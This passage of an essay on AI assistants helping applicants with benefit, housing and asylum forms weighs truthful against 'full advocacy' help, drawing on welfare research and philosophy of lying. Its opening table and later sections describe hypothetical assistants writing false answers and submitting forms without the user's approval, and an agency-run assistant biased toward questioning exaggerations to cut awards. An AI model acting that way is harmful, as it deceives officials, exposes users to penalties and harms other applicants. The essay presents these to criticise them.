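| Is two mornings a week "often"? | Suggests an adviser | Says the form has no definition | Writes "two mornings a week" | Writes "often" |
| Say I was attacked, though I was not | Declines | Explains the question | Declines, and asks what did happen | Writes it |
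| "That fall never happened" | Suggests an adviser | Says answers must be true | Takes the fall out | Leaves it in |
| Fill in the form and send it | Declines | Declines | Fills in known facts and waits for approval | Sends the version most likely to win |

Full advocacy comes off badly here, but the table leaves out people whose true answers would not get them enough to live on.

### When the truth does not pay the rent

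In the late 1980s, the sociologist Kathryn Edin was teaching part-time in Chicago when a student on welfare told her, "Nobody can live on welfare. You've got to cheat to survive." Edin's supervisor asked whether she could prove it, as Ananat, Barnes and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Decades Since Making Ends Meet*. Edin and the anthropologist Laura Lein later studied 379 low-income single mothers in four American cities. About half of them received AFDC, then the main cash benefit for poor families.

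Lein and Edin report in *Single Mothers, Welfare, and Low-Wage Work* that benefits covered only three-fifths of what the mothers on welfare spent. All but one of the 379 mothers in the study found other ways to bring in money. The one who didn't was in danger of losing custody for neglect because her child regularly went without food and adequate clothing. The others mostly cleaned houses, looked after other people's children or collected cans, and few turned to well-paid crime. Those on welfare hid this income because their caseworkers would have cut their cheques by nearly the same amount if they had known about it.

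The American Prospect's *The Real Welfare Problem* (1990) gives a monthly budget for the Chicago mothers. The typical mother spent $724 in cash and got $344 from AFDC, which left a gap of $380. If she earned $380 by babysitting and reported it, and the welfare department took back 90 cents of every dollar, her AFDC would fall to $2 and she would still be $342 short that month.

It is hard to think of a better case for full advocacy than hers. A truthful assistant would have told her to report the $380. It could also have helped her look for other support, but some San Antonio families already got help from as many as 25 agencies a year and barely rose above destitution. Her silence also didn't take another family's place, since AFDC was an entitlement.

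The problem has changed since then. Congress replaced AFDC in 1996, and the share of officially poor families with children that receive cash assistance has fallen from two in three to one in five. Food benefits and tax credits have grown, but cash payments remain low. In most Southern states, the maximum cash benefit for a family of three in 2023 was 11–19% of the poverty line.

### Lying to wrongdoers

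The French writer Benjamin Constant objected that an unconditional duty of truthfulness would forbid a householder from lying to a murderer about where a friend was hiding. Kant accepted this in his 1797 reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, explains that the householder could not keep quiet because the murderer threatened to kill him too unless he said yes or no. Applicants face a much milder version of this pressure, because they can leave a question blank but may lose the benefit if they do.

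Kant argued in the essay that a right to lie would undermine contracts, an argument Timmermann considers woefully inadequate. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, finds a better argument against lying elsewhere in Kant's work. A lie gives the other person no chance to agree to what is really happening, so it uses her reason as a tool. But Korsgaard thinks that this describes an ideal and that people need special principles for dealing with evil. She also argues that Kant's test of whether everyone could act the same way permits lying to a murderer who conceals his purpose. The lie would still work if everybody told it, because each murderer would assume the householder didn't know he was a murderer.

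One of Korsgaard's examples is close to an eligibility assessment. A philanthropist pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find people who meet his criteria and give them money. You know what he is doing and you don't qualify, but you could get the money by lying. Korsgaard concludes that her argument can't show this lie to be impermissible, because he deceived you first. But she sees no good reason to tell it and thinks you should say that you know what he is doing.

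The permission she gives does not extend to most applicants. She assumes that the exchange is outside any institution and that you have not sworn to your answers, but PIP claimants sign a declaration to a government department. The department also says openly that it wants the information to assess need, so if everyone lied to it, it would stop believing them.

Hidalgo's *Resistance to Unjust Immigration Restrictions* offers stronger support for full advocacy. Hidalgo argues that people may deceive someone who poses an unjustified threat to them if the deception is necessary to avert the threat. In his example, Mahmoud is fleeing civil war in Libya, and Spain would bear no significant burden by admitting him. Hidalgo thinks Mahmoud may use a fake passport. He also thinks others may usually do for Mahmoud what Mahmoud may do for himself, so even a smuggler who supplies the passport can be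 acting permissibly. The same defence could apply to an assistant that wrote a false answer for Mahmoud.

However, Hidalgo accepts that a citizen of a reasonably just state should not deceive tax officials who charge him somewhat more than his fair share. A claimant who thinks PIP undervalues his pain seems closer to that taxpayer than to Mahmoud. The babysitting mother is harder to classify, because she can't feed and house her family on what the rules allow.

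*Justifying Resistance to Immigration Law* (2018) rejects Hidalgo's view that injustice is enough to justify breaking an immigration law. It argues that people normally have a duty to comply with a constitutional democracy's immigration laws even if those laws are somewhat unjust, but not if they are egregiously unjust. The article counts a state as a constitutional democracy only if the state gives all its citizens enough resources to make real use of their political rights, so a state that left families hungry might not qualify. Shelby's *Justice, Deviance, and the Dark Ghetto* (2007) argues more directly that injustice changes what poor citizens owe. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 23 Reading Questions* quotes his view that nobody has to submit to institutions beyond "the limits of tolerable injustice", and points out that it is hard to decide where those limits are.

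The philosopher Sissela Bok starts with a strong presumption against lying, as Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. Under her test, a person tempted to lie should look for truthful alternatives, then consider whether reasonable people with different outlooks would accept the lie if they knew about it. Bok wants this outside check because liars easily convince themselves that they have good reasons, while the people they deceive seldom agree. Many reasonable people might excuse the mother who hid her babysitting money, but few, and certainly not Dev, would excuse Grace for inventing seizures to get a flat.

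In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats honesty as a near-absolute rule for himself but makes an exception for "certain forms of navigation of bureaucracy and paperwork", without saying which. The exception is easy to accept for a box confirming that one has read forty pages of terms and conditions, because nobody relies on the answer, but officials do rely on the answers to an eligibility assessment. Mowshowitz is also describing his own conduct, and he wants Claude to meet a very strict standard of honesty.

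### Why the assistant should still not write the lie

Together, these arguments make it plausible that some applicants are morally permitted to lie, but it does not follow that a general-purpose assistant should write the lie for them.

The assistant hears only the user's account, so it can't distinguish the mother with $380 from someone with a full-time salary who tells the same story. It is also poorly placed to judge whether a lie meets Hidalgo's requirement that it be necessary. A refugee who asks for a more dramatic story may already have a sound claim, and a full advocate would replace it with a false one that an interviewer might expose.

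The user, not the assistant, would then bear the penalty. A fabricated asylum claim, for example, can permanently bar a person from immigration benefits. An adult may knowingly accept such a risk, but someone who asks only for "the best answer" may not realise there is one.

The argument from unjust institutions is much weaker for rationed goods than for entitlements, because lying to get a rationed good can harm other applicants. Self-defence may justify deceiving someone who threatens you, but Dev does not threaten Grace. If a town has three flats for ten people who need them, it has failed both Grace and Dev, and Grace's lie makes Dev worse off.

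Finally, false answers reduce the trust that honest applicants depend on. If a developer announced that its assistant would conceal income whenever a benefit seemed too low, welfare offices would stop trusting anything the assistant had helped write. The policy would work only while it stayed secret, so it would fail Bok's test.

Refusing to write the lie still has a downside, because some of the mothers in the study would have been worse off if they had followed a truthful assistant's advice. The assistant should admit that the rules leave a mother in this position without enough money, and it should not lecture or report her. It can check which income counts, look for other help and challenge a wrong decision. She can still leave the babysitting money off the form herself, as those mothers did, so the decision is still hers.

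### Eight requests

The woman in the shelter asks whether her asthma counts as a chronic lung problem on the VI-SPDAT. The assistant can reply, "Yes. Asthma is a long-term lung condition, even if your inhaler controls it." It should be clear about what the question means even though her true answer may raise her score. General information is enough, so sending her to an adviser would waste time.

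The next applicant understates her difficulties. She has written "I wash fine" on her PIP form, though she mentioned earlier that her sister helps her out of the bath on Sundays. The assistant could reply, "You said your sister helps you out of the bath on Sundays. What do you do on the other days?" Perhaps she washes at the sink because she is afraid of getting stuck in the bath. In that case she needs help every day but gets it once a week, and the form has space for help that people need but do not get. The question does not lead her to that answer, so she could equally say that she uses the shower without trouble.

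A man with lupus cannot dress himself in some weeks and dresses easily in others, and he asks an assistant which to describe. The assistant should tell him to describe both, and ask how many of the past twelve weeks were bad and what the others were like. If five were bad, that is 42% of the time, and a PIP descriptor generally has to apply on more than half of days, so the assistant should tell him that those weeks alone may not earn points. If he adds that in two of the other weeks dressing took him an hour, seven of the twelve may count. If the other seven were fine, the assistant should write that down too. Truthful advocacy sometimes produces a losing answer, which a full advocate would avoid by leaving out the good weeks.

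Another PIP claimant asks, "What answer scores highest?" A suitable reply is "The points depend on how much help you need, and I'll show you the scale. First, could you tell me what happened the last three times you cooked?" The claimant then describes his cooking before he sees how it is scored, but if he would rather see the scale first, the assistant should show it to him.

Questions that use an ambiguous frequency word are hard to answer accurately. Suppose a woman has to say whether she "often" forgets her medication, and she misses her tablets about two mornings a week. The assistant could tell her, "The form doesn't define 'often'. If there's room, you could write 'about two mornings a week' and let them decide." The number is clearer to an official than a yes or no. If the form has only yes and no boxes, she should ask the office what "often" means. If nobody can tell her, she could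 imagine a nurse asking the same question, with no benefit at stake, and give that answer.

Suppose a man asks the assistant to write that he was attacked, though he wasn't. His housing questionnaire gives a point to people who have been attacked since becoming homeless. The assistant could reply, "I can't write that, because you've told me it didn't happen. Has anyone threatened you, or are there places where you're afraid to sleep?" If someone is threatening him now, the assistant should help him find safety before returning to the form. Otherwise, he may have a fair complaint about the questionnaire, since it gives no credit for danger to a man who stays awake all night to avoid an attack. He can tell the assessor about that danger, or ask a caseworker to raise it where local rules allow, but he can't report a threat as an attack. The assistant should refuse just as firmly in an asylum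 claim, because the penalties for lying are much worse.

After an hour's work on a PIP form, a claimant might mention that a fall in the shower, which the assistant has already used in two answers, never happened. The assistant could reply, "Then I'll take it out of the washing and dressing answers. Is there anything else in the draft that didn't happen? And what is showering actually like for you?" An assistant that stopped helping here would teach people not to admit mistakes. But if the claimant insists on keeping the fall, the assistant should stop work on the whole form, including the true answers, because one declaration covers all of them and well-written true answers would make the false ones more convincing.

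The last user has given an agent access to his email and files and asks it to complete and submit his form. It could reply, "I've filled in eleven answers from what you told me and left three blank. Please read them all, including the declaration, and tell me if I can send it." If the user has gone into hospital and the deadline is tonight, the agent should ask the office for more time rather than guess the missing answers, provided he has authorised it to contact them, and it should explain that it is an AI agent acting for him. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's comparison of a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a class to a future burglar. The first is more culpable because he does the harm himself. An agent that submits a false answer is more like the first locksmith, so it needs to be more careful than a chatbot that explains a question.

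### Clarifying or interrogating?

Most of these replies contain a question, and too many questions can make an assistant seem like an investigator. A clarifying question is useful if the possible answers would lead to different drafts. "How many weeks were bad?" is useful in this way, but "Are you sure?" usually isn't, because an honest applicant and a dishonest one will both say yes.

Wording also matters. Suppose a woman says she needs help to get dressed, but mentioned last week that she swims on Thursdays. The assistant could ask, "If you can swim, why can't you dress yourself?" It could also say, "An assessor may wonder how you change at the pool. What happens there?" Both questions are about the same apparent contradiction, but with the second she learns why it matters and can more easily give an ordinary answer, such as that a friend helps her in the changing room.

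An assistant that keeps testing a user's story may make the user wary and end up with a less accurate story. In her early research, Edin tried to reinterview poor mothers who had taken part in an earlier survey, but most would not tell her how they got by, because they thought she might be checking up on them. She got much franker answers after people the mothers knew had introduced her.

Answering questions also takes effort, and applicants may be ill, tired or frightened. An assistant should ask about the facts most likely to change the answer, accept "I don't know", and let the applicant stop for the day. It should not ask for proof just to reassure itself, but it can mention that a hospital letter would help the claim, since that does not accuse the applicant of lying.

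### From an entitlement to a queue

Some of these replies should change if applicants are competing for something rationed. The man who asked which answer scores highest can see the PIP scale because it is part of the law that decides his claim. If the woman in the shelter asks the same thing about the VI-SPDAT, which relies on proxies, a better reply would be "I won't rank the answers, but I can explain each question and help you remember what happened."

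The assistant should also handle borderline answers differently depending on the form. Suppose an applicant could honestly describe his difficulty as either "moderate" or "severe". On a PIP form, a truthful advocate can reasonably choose "severe" if the next sentence gives the details, because the official can disagree and no other claimant loses an award. On a housing questionnaire with no space for details, the choice directly affects his place in the queue. The assistant should then help him choose the word he would normally use, and encourage him to ask the assessor if he can't decide.

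If the woman in the shelter has left out her drinking, the assistant should still encourage her to mention it. It should not tell her that other people have it worse or suggest that she give up her place. The assistant has never met those people, and many applicants who understate their needs already believe that others deserve help more.

### When the agency runs the assistant

So far the assistant has worked for the applicant. A benefits department or housing office could also put an assistant on its own website to guide people through its form. That assistant's role would be more like a housing assessor's, since its main job would be to get accurate and comparable answers from everyone.

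Truthful help can distort a queue when only some of the people who understate their needs receive it, as happened when Ella had an assistant and Carla did not. An agency can reduce this distortion by building the same follow-up questions into every application and having staff ask them by telephone or in person for people who don't use the website. The woman who "washes fine" would then get the question about the other days even if she hadn't thought to ask for help.

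Applicants may mistake the agency's assistant for their own adviser. Before the conversation starts, the agency should tell them that it runs the assistant and explain what it records and who can read the conversation. Someone who admits a false answer to an independent assistant can still correct it in private, but admitting it to the agency's assistant may be much like telling an official.

The agency should judge an applicant on the answers she submits, not her drafts. She may first type that she needs help three days a week, then count properly and change it to four. Fraud-detection software could treat the change as suspicious, though a careful applicant should make such corrections. If the agency intends to keep earlier answers, it should warn her beforehand.

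An agency could reasonably stop its assistant from revealing secret weights or drafting an appeal against the agency's own decision, provided that the assistant tells people it can't help with these tasks and directs them to an independent adviser. Under the rules Mowshowitz quotes, a business or agency that builds on Claude can restrict what Claude does but can't make it give users false information or use deceptive tactics that could harm them. For example, an agency that wanted to save money could not have Claude tell eligible people that they were unlikely to qualify.

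The agency saves money when its assistant corrects an exaggeration and spends money when it corrects an understatement, so it has a reason to train the assistant to notice exaggerations more often. This bias would be harder to spot because each question the assistant asked might be reasonable. Outside auditors could test for it with invented applicants, 100 who exaggerate their needs and 100 who understate them. If the assistant questioned 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the agency would be using it to cut awards rather than to get accurate answers.
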